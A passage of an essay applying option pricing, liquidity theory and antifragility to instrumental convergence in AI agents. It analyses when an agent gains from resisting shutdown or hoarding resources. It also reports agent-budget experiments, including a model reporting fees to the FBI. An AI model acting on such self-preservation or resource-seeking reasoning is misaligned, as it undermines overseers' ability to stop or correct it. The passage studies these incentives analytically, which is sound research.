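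The holder of a put receives the strike instead of paying it, so every day of delay costs interest, and early exercise can be right on any day. Thorstad's agent is in a similar position. Shutting down is worth 27 to it, but if it could stay at the start for one extra step, shutting down would be worth only 24.3. The agent would gain nothing from the delay, since it already knows what it wants.

Grasselli measures the payout as the return investors would require on a traded asset with the same risk, minus the project's growth rate, so it doesn't have to be an actual payment. For an agent that maximizes expected discounted value, the payout rate is its discount rate minus the project's growth rate. In the base case of the investment rule, where volatility is 20%, an agent that discounts by 4% a year and faces a project with no expected growth has a payout rate of 4% and should wait until the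 project is worth twice its cost. McDonald and Siegel (1986) found the same multiple for parameters they considered reasonable.

If the opportunity instead shrinks by 4% a year on average, the payout rate is 8%. The equation for $\beta$ becomes $\beta^2-3\beta-2=0$, which gives $\beta=3.56$ and a threshold of 1.39 times the cost.

An opportunity can also vanish all at once, because of an accident or because a rival takes it. If an unused opportunity has a constant yearly chance $\lambda$ of disappearing, its value must grow faster while it lasts to make up for the risk:

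$$\tfrac12\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1)+(r-\delta)\beta-(r+\lambda)=0.$$

With $\lambda$ at 4%, $\beta$ is 2.56 and the threshold is 1.64 times the cost. The average loss is 4% a year in both cases, but steady shrinkage gives the agent more reason to invest early, because when the project's value falls by 4% and its cost stays the same, the right to invest loses more than 4% of its value.

When an agent should invest depends heavily on whether investing ends the danger. Suppose the project costs 100 and brings a fluctuating income forever. In the base case, the agent should invest once the income reaches 8 a year. If the 4% danger threatens only the unused opportunity, the agent should invest at 6.6. But if the same danger could also cut off the income after the agent has invested, each unit of income is worth half as much, and the agent should wait for 13.1. An agent that faces no danger but discounts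 by 8% instead of 4% should also wait for 13.1, so greater impatience does not always make an agent act sooner. This agent accepts a smaller margin over cost, as the threshold of 1.64 implies, but the income has to be higher before the project is worth that much to it.

A completely impatient agent has no reason to keep its options open. Turner and colleagues consider an agent with $\gamma=0$, which cares only about the reward in the next state. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, going left and going right in the two-room example are equally likely to be best, because the agent ignores what lies beyond the doorways.

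### An agent that never spends

As the payout rate falls toward zero, the threshold rises without limit. With interest at 4%, volatility at 20% and a project that costs 100:

| Payout rate | Invest when value reaches | Value of the right when the project is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.39 × cost | 12 |
| 4% | 2 × cost | 25 |
| 2% | 3.41 × cost | 43 |
| 1% | 6.37 × cost | 60 |
| 0.1% | 60 × cost | 92 |

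When the payout rate is zero, the holder never invests, but the right to invest is worth as much as the project. In *Rational Theory of Warrant Pricing*, Samuelson (1965) encountered the same result with perpetual warrants, calls with no expiry date, which earlier theory priced at the full value of the stock. He called the result paradoxical and pointed out that Tri-Continental's perpetual warrants sold for less than its stock and that holders kept converting them.

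An investor can sell an option that is never worth exercising, but an agent that can't sell may have no best plan. Suppose its resources grow by 10% a step, and at some point it spends them all for a reward equal to the amount spent. With $\gamma=0.95$, each step of delay multiplies the value of the plan by $1.1\times0.95=1.045$, so whatever date the agent picks, a later one is better. But if it reasons this way at every step, it never spends anything and gets zero.

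This is the purest version of an agent that accumulates means forever, but small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. A 5% chance per step of losing everything lowers the factor to 0.993, which is below 1, so the agent should spend immediately. A low enough growth rate would have the same effect.

Diminishing returns also give an agent a reason to stop accumulating end states. Suppose it starts with one end state and adds another at each step. The rewards are independent and uniform, as before, and the agent learns them only when it stops. At $\gamma=0.9$, stopping with one, two, three or four end states is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, so the agent should stop at three. At $\gamma=0.99$, it should stop at nine or ten.

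The paradox can't arise in Turner and colleagues' environments. They have finitely many states, so an optimal policy exists for any $\gamma$ below 1, and the agent eventually runs out of things to accumulate. But their results about heading for larger sets of end states concern an agent that maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited future. A delay of any finite length doesn't lower that agent's average reward. This is close to assuming a payout rate of zero, and anyone applying the results to a real system would have to defend that assumption about the agent's patience.

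An agent with an ordinary goal and some risk of losing what it has should gather resources such as money and computing power for a while, then use them. These resources are useful for what the agent can get with them, and at some point gathering more would reduce its total reward.

### How value drains away

A call's time value falls to zero by expiry, and if nothing else changes, it falls faster as expiry approaches. Traders call this *time decay*.

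The pattern is easiest to see in a call whose strike equals today's asset price plus interest up to expiry. For this call $d_1=\tfrac12\sigma\sqrt T$ and $d_2=-d_1$, so the Black–Scholes formula reduces to

$$C=S\left[N\!\left(\tfrac12\sigma\sqrt T\right)-N\!\left(-\tfrac12\sigma\sqrt T\right)\right].$$

The bracket is the area of a thin strip under the middle of the normal curve. The strip is $\sigma\sqrt T$ wide and about $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.4$ high, and so

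$$C\approx0.4\,S\,\sigma\sqrt T.$$

Gundersen (2023), in *Estimating ATM Option Prices*, derives the rule this way and credits it to a 1988 paper by Brenner and Subrahmanyam. Gundersen checks it on an Apple option with the stock at \$174.50, 20% volatility and a week to expiry. The rule gives \$1.95, and the option last traded at \$1.86. Pan (2017), in *Options, Part 1*, warns that the rule becomes imprecise when volatility is high or expiry is far off, because the top of the curve is no longer flat across the strip.

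For a price of 100 and volatility of 20%, the call is worth about 8 with a year left, 4 with three months left and 0.8 with about four days left. It loses about half its value in the first nine months and the rest in the last three.

These figures assume that the asset's price hasn't moved relative to the strike, so the decay is what the holder loses when the price stays still. With zero interest and no expected growth in the asset, the call that costs 8 also pays 8 on average, because large payoffs in some years make up for the years when it pays nothing.

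An agent with a deadline can show a similar pattern. Suppose it is on a long line of places with $t$ moves left. On each move it can go one place left or right, or stay, so it can reach $2t+1$ places. Its reward depends only on where it ends up, and each place's reward is again uniform between 0 and 1. If it learns all the rewards at that point, it can expect a reward of $(2t+1)/(2t+2)$.

| Moves left | Places in reach | Expected best | Lost if the news comes one move later |
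|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.955 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.917 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.833 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | |

With ten moves left, the expected best is 21/22, and wasting one move hardly matters because the tenth move adds only two places to a long list. The last move is worth 1/4, so the value drops more sharply toward expiry than the call's does.

The cause of the decay is different, however. A call loses time value because there is less time for news to move the price, while the agent on the line loses value because it has less time to travel. Once the agent knows where the best place is and sets off, it loses no value as it moves, since it can still reach that place. An agent that is waiting for news and needs time to act on it faces both kinds of decay.

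### Becoming less choosy

The holder should also accept a smaller gain as expiry approaches. Grasselli proves that the investment threshold falls over time if the cost grows at the interest rate. At the deadline, the holder should invest in anything worth more than its cost.

A simple case shows how fast an agent's cutoff for accepting an offer can fall as the deadline nears. The agent receives one offer per step, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It can accept only one, can't return to an offer it has declined, and doesn't discount later offers. On the last step it should accept any offer. With one more offer to come, it should decline anything below 1/2, the next offer's expected value. With two to come the cutoff is 0.625, and with nine to come it is 0.85.

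All this assumes that the agent knows the deadline. Suppose instead that after each offer there is a 10% chance that no more will come. If the agent declines everything, it can still expect nine more offers on average. But its situation never changes: the outlook after a hundred offers is the same as after one. The cutoff $v$ must therefore be constant, and it solves

$$v=0.9\times\frac{1+v^2}{2},$$

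which gives 0.63. The agent keeps that standard for as long as the offers last, with no decay and no last-minute rush. It also does worse than the agent that knows nine offers remain and can hold out for 0.85.

Carr (1998), in *Randomization and the American Put*, found the same two effects in the pricing of financial options. Carr replaced the fixed expiry date of an American put with a random one that has a constant chance of arriving at any moment. The expected time to expiry then stays the same as time passes, so the option has no time decay and the price at which to exercise it stays constant. The problem becomes equivalent to one with no deadline and a different discount rate. The random-expiry put is worth substantially less than a put with a fixed expiry at the same average date, because its owner has to decide without knowing when it will expire. Carr's holder still collects the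 exercise value at expiry, whereas the agent gets nothing if it is still declining offers when the end comes.

In a middle case, Carr also divides the option's life into several stages of random length. The price that triggers exercise moves in steps, one per stage, and with enough stages the results approach those for a fixed date. An agent that can't predict when it will be shut down but can recognize the stages leading up to shutdown should behave similarly, lowering its standards as each stage begins.

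Whether an agent shows anything like time decay therefore depends on what it knows about when it will stop. Option theory predicts growing urgency for an AI system with a known deadline, such as Friday, but not for one that faces only a hazard because it expects to run until someone happens to replace it.

### Expiry that the holder can move

Unlike the holder of a listed option, who can't extend the expiry date, an agent may be able to postpone its own end. The value of this form of self-preservation is the value of the extra time.

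In the base case, the unused opportunity carries a 4% yearly risk of disappearing. If the project is currently worth its cost of 100, removing this risk raises the value of the right to invest from 18 to 25, so the agent should pay up to 7 to remove it. If the project is worth 180, the agent facing the risk would invest at once and gain 80. Without the risk, the right is worth 81, so removing the risk is worth 1. If the project is worth 200 or more, removing the risk is worth nothing, because the agent would invest immediately either way.

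An agent that is about to use its options thus has little reason to protect them, and less than an agent that has no good use for them yet. A fixed drive to survive, by contrast, would be equally strong in both cases.

But the calculation leaves out what happens after the agent acts. Suppose it has invested in a project that brings in 8 a year, which is worth 200 at a 4% discount rate. If the project stops when the agent is shut down, a 4% yearly chance of shutdown reduces its value to 100. The agent would pay up to 100 to remove that danger, even though it has no options left. An agent that wants paperclips and runs the only paperclip factory protects itself mainly to keep the factory running. Keeping options open explains part of self-preservation, but it may be a small part for an agent carrying out a settled plan.

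Turner and colleagues' model doesn't track how much time is left, and it treats shutdown as a place the agent can enter or avoid. They describe living with some options as seeking more power than dying with none. This gives the direction of the agent's incentive to avoid shutdown, but the strength of that incentive depends on what the agent would do with the extra time. On the line, one extra move is worth 1/4 to an agent that has none left and only 1/264 to an agent that has ten. An agent already at its favorite place gains nothing from an extra move, however many it has left.

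### Short, fixed tasks

Resources that would help with almost any goal are less worth acquiring when the deadline is short, and they are useless if there isn't time to acquire them and then use them. Suppose the agent on the line can spend four moves building a vehicle that then carries it two places per move. With ten moves, it could reach 12 places in each direction instead of 10, which raises the expected best from 0.955 to 0.962. With eight moves, the vehicle makes no difference, and with five, building it leaves the agent worse off.

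The same deadline can make extra time very valuable, as the last rows of the table show. Whether a short task keeps an agent modest therefore depends on where the deadline comes from. If the goal counts only what the agent achieves by step ten, surviving to step eleven brings no reward, and the agent has no reason to postpone anything. If the goal has no end date but somebody plans to switch the agent off after step ten, the agent would gain from an eleventh step, and its incentive to obtain one is strongest just before the switch-off.

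A short task limits the value of open futures only if both the time for acting and the period that counts toward the goal are short. A goal judged at step ten can still cover lasting effects. For example, an agent given ten steps to leave a building secure for the next century might use them to set up something that keeps acting afterwards.

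## Cash, liquidity and general-purpose resources

Money is the clearest example of a resource that helps with almost any goal. Someone who holds 100 in cash can choose later among all the things that 100 will buy, so holding cash resembles holding an option on each of them. If the holder will learn what each use is worth before spending, the cash is worth the expected value of whichever use turns out to be best. The premium on this option is the return the money could have earned in the meantime.

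Unlike a call, though, cash doesn't fix a price. A call with a strike of 100 on the earlier asset, which ends at 130 or 70 with even odds, pays 15 on average. Someone with 100 in cash can buy about 0.77 units at 130 or 1.43 units at 70, and either purchase is worth 100. Cash has option value only if the holder may learn something that changes what a purchase is worth to them without changing its price equally. A firm that learns its factory would be worth 160 can still build it for 100. An agent that learns which of two tools suits its goal is in a similar position if the sellers' prices don't depend on that goal.

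### Why people hold money

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes used the term *liquidity preference* for how much of their wealth people want to hold as money in different circumstances. McGraw Hill's *Origin of the Idea* lists his three motives for holding money: to make regular purchases, to cover unexpected expenses, and to wait for better opportunities, such as higher interest rates or lower share prices.

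Keynes's account of the third motive, which he called speculative, relies on a forecast, even though this motive sounds the most like an option. *Mr.Keynes and the... Complexity!* (2023) quotes a passage in which the person with a reason to hold cash expects interest rates to end up higher than the market assumes. A bond that pays 5 a year forever is worth 100 at a 5% interest rate and 83 at 6%, so somebody who is sure that rates are about to reach 6% should wait to buy. An option holder needs no such forecast. If people could sell bonds at any time at no cost, someone without a forecast would gain no flexibility from cash, because a bondholder could do anything a cash holder could.

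In 1974, the economist John Hicks argued that people value liquidity when they make a sequence of choices, learn something between them, and find that an early choice limits the later ones or makes them more expensive (Kapur, 2010, *Liquidity Preference and Information*). Under these conditions, liquidity leaves people free to respond to what they learn.

That freedom has proved hard to measure. In 1986, Lippman and McCall proposed measuring an asset's illiquidity by how long it takes to sell under the best selling policy. Kapur points out that, by this measure, higher search costs can make an asset more liquid, because they push the owner to accept a lower price sooner. Frank Hahn's 1990 index is the amount an investor would pay in advance to escape future transaction costs. It could apply to an agent whose resources have no market price, although Kapur objects that it mostly measures the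 value of the information itself.

### The Jones–Ostroy argument

Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, tie the value of a flexible position to how much information its holder expects to receive. In their model, a person takes a position, gets some news and can then move to another position, perhaps at a cost. One position is more flexible than another if it leaves more positions within reach at any given cost. News is more informative if the person's probabilities will move further when it arrives, in the sense of a mean-preserving spread. Only someone who can move can gain from more informative news, and they never lose by it, so the flexible position becomes more attractive relative to the rigid one as the expected news becomes more informative.

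Kapur proves this for an investor who can either put everything into one of several irreversible projects now or hold cash and choose next period. Suppose there are two projects, each costing 100, and conditions are equally likely to favor either one. The favored project will be worth 130 and the other 80. Committing today also earns 6 in income, which the investor misses by holding cash. Before the second period, the investor gets a hint about which project conditions will favor.

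| Accuracy of the hint | Commit today | Hold cash and follow the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 111 | 105 |
| 60% | 111 | 110 |
| 80% | 111 | 120 |
| 100% | 111 | 130 |

The middle column never changes, because an investor who has already committed can't act on news. The investor should hold cash if the hint is right more than 62% of the time.

As with uncertainty about goals, uncertainty is no reason to wait if no new information will resolve it. But uncertainty can increase the effect of information that does arrive. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, report Jones and Ostroy's argument that people with less confidence in their initial beliefs revise them more in response to the same evidence, which has the same effect as better information.

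Nishimura and Ozaki (2014), in *Liquidity Preference and Knightian Uncertainty*, extend the idea to a fund manager who sees a new investment opportunity every period and can invest only the cash in hand. They describe cash as an "enabler" of a call option. Suppose each opportunity returns either 120 or 80 per 100 invested, with even odds, and the manager discounts by 0.9 per period. The lowest return worth accepting, $v$, solves

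$$v=0.9\left(\tfrac12\times120+\tfrac12 v\right),$$

which gives 98. If the returns are 140 and 60 instead, it rises to 115, so more risk makes the manager hold out for more and keep more cash on average.

Not knowing the probabilities has the opposite effect. If the manager believes only that the chance of a 120 is between 30% and 70%, and judges each plan by its worst case, the lowest acceptable return falls to 88, because investing now brings a known return while the value of waiting depends on probabilities the manager doesn't trust. An agent with this kind of caution would therefore spend its reserves sooner as its world became harder to understand.

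### Why trading costs are not enough

Salanié and Treich show that the expense of trading other assets is not enough to explain why people hold money. In their version of the Jones–Ostroy model, an investor's payoff is proportional to the amount held, and the cost of adjusting depends only on the size of the trade. An investor who starts with 10 shares and one who starts with 50 will then respond to good news by buying the same number of extra shares, at the same cost and for the same gain. The value of the news doesn't depend on the starting position, so expecting more informative news is no reason to start with more cash.

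In the original model, the demand for money comes from a limit on holdings. Investors can't sell assets they don't own, and can't own more than one unit of each. The limit in Kapur's second example is closer to everyday experience: an investor can spend no more next period than the cash they kept. As long as each extra unit invested adds no more than the one before, better information never reduces the advantage of keeping more cash.

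If smoothly rising costs replace the limits, the result becomes ambiguous, and better information can even favor the less flexible choice. As an intuition, Salanié and Treich suggest that information favors choices that increase the losses from later mistakes, because a better-informed person makes fewer mistakes and can let more depend on each decision.

An agent has reason to hold cash for its option value mainly when it can't borrow whatever it needs at the moment it needs it. Such an agent should also be reluctant to tie its money up. *Liquidity Preference Under Uncertainty* (Baldwin and Meyer, 1978) models an investor with limited capital who doesn't know what opportunities will come. This investor demands a higher return on long-term assets that can't be resold, and the extra return rises with the length of the investment.

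### Saving for a bad year

People also build up reserves for a reason that has nothing to do with choosing among uses. Consider somebody with an income of 100 this year who will earn either 150 or 50 next year, with even odds. There is no interest, and money buys only one good. If the person's utility from consuming $c$ is $\ln c$, the best amount to save, $s$, makes an extra unit equally useful in both years:

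$$\frac{1}{100-s}=\frac12\left(\frac{1}{150+s}+\frac{1}{50+s}\right).$$

The solution is about 11. If next year's income were certain to be 100, the person would save nothing.

This is *precautionary saving*. Risk raises saving here because marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, is a convex function of consumption, so by Jensen's inequality uncertain income raises average marginal utility. Risk aversion alone is not enough to cause this, since a person with quadratic utility dislikes risk but has linear marginal utility, and so would save nothing in this example. Miles Kimball, in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (1990), called the relevant property *prudence* and measured it by $-u'''/u''$, where $u''$ and $u'''$ are the second and third derivatives of the utility function.

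Either motive can exist without the other. The saver above never chooses between uses and would be just as happy with a bond that matures next year. Nishimura and Ozaki's fund manager is risk-neutral, and therefore not prudent, but still holds cash. The prospect of better information can also make a prudent person save either more or less, depending on the exact utility functions. Salanié and Treich discuss someone who eats a cake of unknown size over three periods, learns more about its size after the first, and saves by eating less in that first period.

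An agent that only adds up its rewards may have neither a precautionary-saving motive nor an option motive. Precautionary saving requires a curved utility function, and the option motive requires a later choice that news could change.

### What firms do

Firms' cash holdings provide large-scale evidence, but they don't cleanly separate the motives for holding cash. In *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?*, Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2009) found that the average US industrial firm held 10.5% of its assets in cash in 1980 and 23.2% in 2006, when it could have repaid all its debt with cash. They attribute the rise mainly to riskier cash flows, along with smaller inventories and more spending on research. They found no consistent evidence that managers were hoarding cash for their own benefit.

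Almeida, Campello and Weisbach (2004), in *The Cash Flow Sensitivity of Cash*, tested whether borrowing limits affect how firms save cash. They sorted US manufacturing firms from 1971 to 2000 by signs of how easily each could raise money, such as size and credit rating. Firms that seemed constrained saved part of any extra cash flow, while the others showed no systematic tendency to do so. This fits the theory well, since a firm that can always borrow doesn't need to keep cash to take an opportunity.

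But we would also expect both findings if firms only wanted to survive a bad year. Keynes warned that money held for different purposes forms "a single pool", which its holder might not divide up even in their own mind. We can't tell from the size of a firm's cash balance what the money is for, and the same will be true of an AI agent's balance.

### Resources in a formal model

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical version of the claim that agents with many different goals would acquire resources. In its model, the universe consists of separate regions. The resources an agent allocates to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that needs some resources along the way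 but replaces them all and produces extra, like building solar panels.

Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in some region, and a cheap lunch there would use only resources the agent can spare. One theorem states that at least one of the agent's best plans then extracts resources from the region. This is fairly weak, since leaving the region alone might be equally good. A second theorem states that every best plan extracts resources if they allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them. A third extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about the region, if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most the agent could lose in the region.

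Their toy example has regions made of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and flipping a bit uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in its home region, which starts as 000. A second region starts as 111. Using only its home region, the agent can burn one bit to flip another and end with a single 1. If it burns the whole second region instead, it can flip all three home bits. Caring a little about the second region doesn't stop the agent from burning it. If each 1 there is worth $w$ to the agent and each 1 at home is worth 1, the agent burns all three of the second region's bits when $w$ is below 1/2, one when $w$ is between 1/2 and 1, and none when $w$ is above 1.

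Option value plays no part in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, because the agent knows how every action will turn out and picks its whole plan at the start. It collects energy only because it already knows what it will spend it on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that resources are "never detrimental", which is true in their model because the agent can leave resources unused in its pool without penalty. Tarsney counts the model's rules for how resources generate more resources among the substantial assumptions that limit the model's support for instrumental convergence in general.

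Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent would leave people's resources alone if taking them used more resources than the agent would gain. They consider this implausible for a superintelligent machine, since each square meter of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day. They may be right about energy for such a machine, but a weaker agent might use fewer resources by buying what it needs than by taking it.

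### Money, energy and computing power

Cash is liquid only while other people accept it. In a passage that Kapur quotes, Keynes wrote that ideas of what makes an asset liquid depend on "social practices and institutions". Hayes notes that Keynes even ranked land as highly liquid in some historical periods, although it can never have been easy to convert into other things. People may stop accepting an agent's money just when the agent needs to spend it. Kapur describes a similar problem with houses, which owners often have to sell in a recession, when prices are low. Suppose an agent keeps 100 for emergencies, and sellers will deal with it 90% of the time in general but only 30% of the time in an emergency. The reserve is then worth about 30 to the agent, not 90.

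An agent can use stored energy without anyone having to accept it as payment, but the energy leaks away and can only run machines the agent already has. Computing hardware can serve many goals but becomes outdated. If a unit of computing costs $1 today and the price falls by 30% a year, $100 buys 100 units now or about 143 next year. An agent with no use for the computing this year should keep the money, unless it expects a shortage or fears that nobody will sell to it later.

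Reserves of any kind may need storage, maintenance and protection. A spare generator might cost 8 a year to maintain and prevent a loss of 100 if the power fails. If the chance of a failure is 5% a year, the generator saves an average of 5 a year, so a risk-neutral agent shouldn't keep it even if it were free.

An agent can gain resources without gaining many options, because many useful resources suit only one purpose. Suppose a specialized machine is worth 100 for the task it was built for and 20 for anything else, while a general-purpose machine is worth 80 for every task. The agent should choose the specialized machine if it is more than 75% sure that it will face that task. An agent that knows its goal and has settled on a plan should therefore spend its money on specialized equipment quite early. For example, a factory full of wire-bending machines helps a paperclip maximizer make paperclips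 but gives it few other options.

### Agents with budgets

Researchers have begun to study what AI agents do with money. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested language models on running a simulated vending machine business. Each model started with \$500, paid \$2 a day in fees, ordered stock by email and set its own prices. The better models of the time usually spent their money on stock and made a profit, but results varied widely between runs. Runs typically went wrong because the model got confused, for example by believing that an order had arrived when it hadn't. One model decided to close the business and then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

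Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a Claude model in charge of a small real shop in the company's office for about a month. The model spent too freely, gave discounts when customers asked, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and finished with less money than it started with.

The two experiments found no hoarding, but they could not reveal much about motive. *Vending-Bench* scores an agent by its final net worth, which includes cash, so it rewards the agent for accumulating money. An idle balance also does not show that an agent values flexibility, because the agent may have forgotten to order stock.

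A better test would make leftover money worthless at the end and vary only what the agent expects to learn. In the two-project example, an agent that holds cash for its option value should commit at once when the hint is 60% accurate and wait when it is 80% accurate. An agent that waits in both cases either has another reason for holding cash or has misjudged the hint's value.

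## Antifragility and the price of optionality

An agent that keeps cash so that it can choose later pays for that option with the return it gives up. In his 2012 book *Antifragile*, Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, popularized his argument that most such options cost very little and that people should collect them.

The essay *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)* (Taleb, 2012) begins with convex payoffs. A cook making hummus adds a spice, tastes the result and keeps the change only if it improves the dish. Wilder experiments can lead to better discoveries, and the cook can throw away the failures. Taleb calls things that gain from disorder in this way *antifragile*, and things that lose from it, such as a coffee cup, *fragile*.

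Taleb's next premise is that such positions are cheap. Financial options may be expensive, according to a passage in 25iq's *A Dozen Things I've Learned from Nassim Taleb about Optionality/Investing* (2013), but "most interesting options are free, or at the worst, cheap". Taleb also holds that someone with a convex position needs little foresight. The book's example is the Greek philosopher Thales, who, as Distill Notes' *Options Are Greater Than Intelligence* retells it, paid a small fee before the harvest for the right to use the region's olive presses and made a fortune when the harvest was large. Aristotle credited Thales's knowledge of the stars, while Taleb credits the option. If all this is right, people should run many small trials and keep what works instead of making long plans.

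Thales did not have to predict the harvest, but he did need some foresight to know that the fee was small. At a price of 15, the earlier call with a strike of 100 is a bad buy if the asset will end at 120 or 80, and a bargain if it will end at 140 or 60. The buyer has to judge how far the asset's price will move, though not in which direction.

It also matters who bears the losses from failures. Taleb writes that genetic mutations come at no cost, but an organism with a harmful mutation may die of it. The species holds the option, while the organism bears the loss that corresponds to the option's premium. Similarly, a developer that runs a thousand copies of an AI agent and keeps the best result has a convex position, but a discarded copy does not.

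Spreading a budget over many trials, as Taleb recommends, doesn't by itself raise the expected return. Suppose someone can spend 1,000 on a single trial with a prize of 500,000 or on a thousand trials with a prize of 500 each, and every trial has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success. Spreading the money raises the chance of winning something from 0.1% to 63%, but the average winnings are 500 either way, half of what the trials cost. If the chance of success per trial stays the same, smaller trials have a higher expected return only if the prize shrinks by less than the cost does, which here means a prize above 500 for each small trial, and this may happen in research.

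### The formal version

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, the first version of a paper published in 2013, define fragility by how fast the bad tail of a distribution grows when outcomes become more spread out. Let $\Omega$ be the center of the distribution, $K$ a breaking point below it and $f$ the probability density. Then

$$s^-=\int_{-\infty}^{\Omega}(\Omega-x)f(x)\,dx,\qquad \xi(K)=\int_{-\infty}^{K}(\Omega-x)f(x)\,dx.$$

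$s^-$ measures the whole downside, and $\xi(K)$ counts only outcomes below the breaking point. Fragility is the rate at which $\xi(K)$ rises with $s^-$. For example, if something's value is normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and it breaks at 70, then $\xi(70)$ is about 0.044. If the standard deviation is really 11, $\xi(70)$ is about 0.106, so a standard deviation 10% higher than assumed makes $\xi(70)$ 2.4 times as large. The definition doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk, so Taleb and Douady can apply it to a coffee cup.

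To be antifragile, a payoff must have a bad tail that is not very sensitive to the spread and a good tail that gains from a wider spread at least in proportion to the source of the randomness. A payoff that gains disproportionately from large rises but also loses disproportionately from large falls therefore counts as fragile.

Taleb and Douady also give a quick test that needs no probability distribution. Suppose a government expects 9% unemployment and a budget deficit of 200 billion. At 8% unemployment the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. Those two deficits average 312.5 billion, much worse than the expected 200 billion, so the budget is fragile to errors in the forecast.

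Neither the definition nor the test includes the cost of getting into a position. If a buyer pays $c$ for an exposure with payoff $f(X)$, the cost cancels out of the gap that measures convexity:

$$E[f(X)-c]-\big(f(E[X])-c\big)=E[f(X)]-f(E[X]).$$

The call on an asset that ends at 130 or 70 pays 15 more on average than it would if the asset ended at its average price, whatever the buyer paid for the call. A buyer who pays 5 gains 10 on average and one who pays 25 loses 10, but both hold equally convex positions.

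Critics have compared Taleb's advice to buying lottery tickets, which also combine a small, fixed loss with a large possible gain. Taleb replies that lotteries are artificial, with a known top prize, while research has no known upper limit. The difference is real, but an unknown upper limit doesn't mean that the average payoff exceeds the cost.

### Antifragile AI systems

Several recent papers apply the idea to AI and other automated systems, though not all in the same sense. Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday (2026), in *Beyond Resilience*, apply the convexity definition to the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, including defenses that learn from attacks. To qualify, a system must perform better on average under varied stress than under constant stress at the average level, and after adapting it must also perform better than it did before under the same stress. In their illustration,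 stress $\epsilon$ is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and performance is $1-0.3\epsilon^2$ before adaptation and $1+0.2\epsilon^2$ afterwards. The convexity gap, which is the difference measured in the first test, rises from −0.025 to 0.017. They don't claim that any real system has passed both tests.

de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026), in *When Stress Becomes Signal*, borrow the mathematics but apply it to something other than performance. They gave five arrangements of language-model agents 500 banking-risk prompts containing contradictions, overload, ambiguity and stale data. Judged quality fell by 32% to 35% compared with clean prompts. They then estimated from the judge's scores how much stress each answer reflected, and found that this estimated stress varied more than the stress they had designed. They call this "antifragility-compatible", meaning that a future system might learn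 from the variation. It is not evidence that the agents gained from disorder. The drop in quality doesn't prove that they were fragile in Taleb's sense either, since that would require comparing varied stress with constant stress of the same average.

In *Position*, which argues that AI safety needs an antifragile perspective, Jin and Lee (2025) explicitly depart from Taleb and Douady. They measure *regret*, the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy in use, and call a system antifragile if its average regret falls over time. If the gap is 10, then 6, then 2, average regret falls from 10 to 8 to 6, so the system qualifies, even if nothing disturbed it and it simply kept learning. Reducing average regret is a sensible goal for safety testing, but it has little to do with convexity.

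Measures based on improvement can also produce odd rankings. *RESMETRIC* (2025), which presents a tool for analyzing resilience, compares four systems by how they cope with successive dips in performance. An "offline" system had the highest antifragility score under both methods of detecting dips, and a self-adaptive system that performed better overall had the lowest score under one of those methods. A system that copes badly at first may have more room to improve.

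### The barbell

Taleb's practical advice is the *barbell*, a combination of two extremes with nothing in the middle. Value Investing World's *Nassim Taleb and barbells* (2013) reproduces a passage from the book in which an investor puts 90% in inflation-protected cash and 10% in extremely risky securities. The investor can lose at most 10%, however badly they misjudge the risks, and still has a chance of a very large gain. Someone who puts everything in medium-risk securities could lose it all after a similar misjudgment.

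Taleb treats avoiding ruin as a precondition for seeking gains. In the same passage, he describes the barbell as "insurance of survival" and rejects judging it by its return. This partly answers the earlier worry about an agent that loses everything below a threshold. If the agent has 100 units and can't survive with fewer than 70, it can risk at most 30, however convex the bet.

However, the barbell's guarantee covers only one round. If the risky part loses everything every year and the investor restores it to 10% each time, only about 35 of the original 100 will be left after ten years. The barbell also needs something safe for the other 90%. An agent that runs on a single server, which somebody else can switch off, may have nothing safe to hold.

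### What option buyers have earned

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* introduces antifragility with a \$1 option to buy oil next year at today's price of \$10. The buyer profits only if oil ends above \$11. There is no reason to expect the market price of \$1 to be a bargain, and options on stock indexes have usually been overpriced.

A *straddle* combines a call and a put with the same strike, so it gains from a large price move in either direction. Coval and Shumway (2001), in *Expected Option Returns*, examined S&P index straddles weighted to cancel exposure to the market's direction, which is close to buying convexity alone. These straddles lost about 3% a week on average. At that rate, an investment would shrink to about a fifth of its starting value in a year.

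Puts did even worse. Broadie, Chernov and Johannes cite average monthly returns on S&P 500 puts of −40% when the strike is near the current index level and −95% when it is far below. They caution that option returns are far from normally distributed, which complicates the usual measures of whether a return is excessive for its risk. The volatility implied by index option prices has also generally been higher than the market's later volatility. Options on single stocks have looked closer to fairly priced, and in some samples cheap.

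Calls are more complicated because they also benefit when the market rises. Coval and Shumway found that index calls with higher strikes earned higher average returns, as standard theory predicts. Constantinides, Jackwerth and Savov found the opposite in data from 1986 to 2007.

Ilmanen (2012), in *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?*, surveyed a wide range of investments and found "unambiguous" evidence that, over the long run, people who sold financial insurance or lottery-like assets earned money and people who bought them did poorly.

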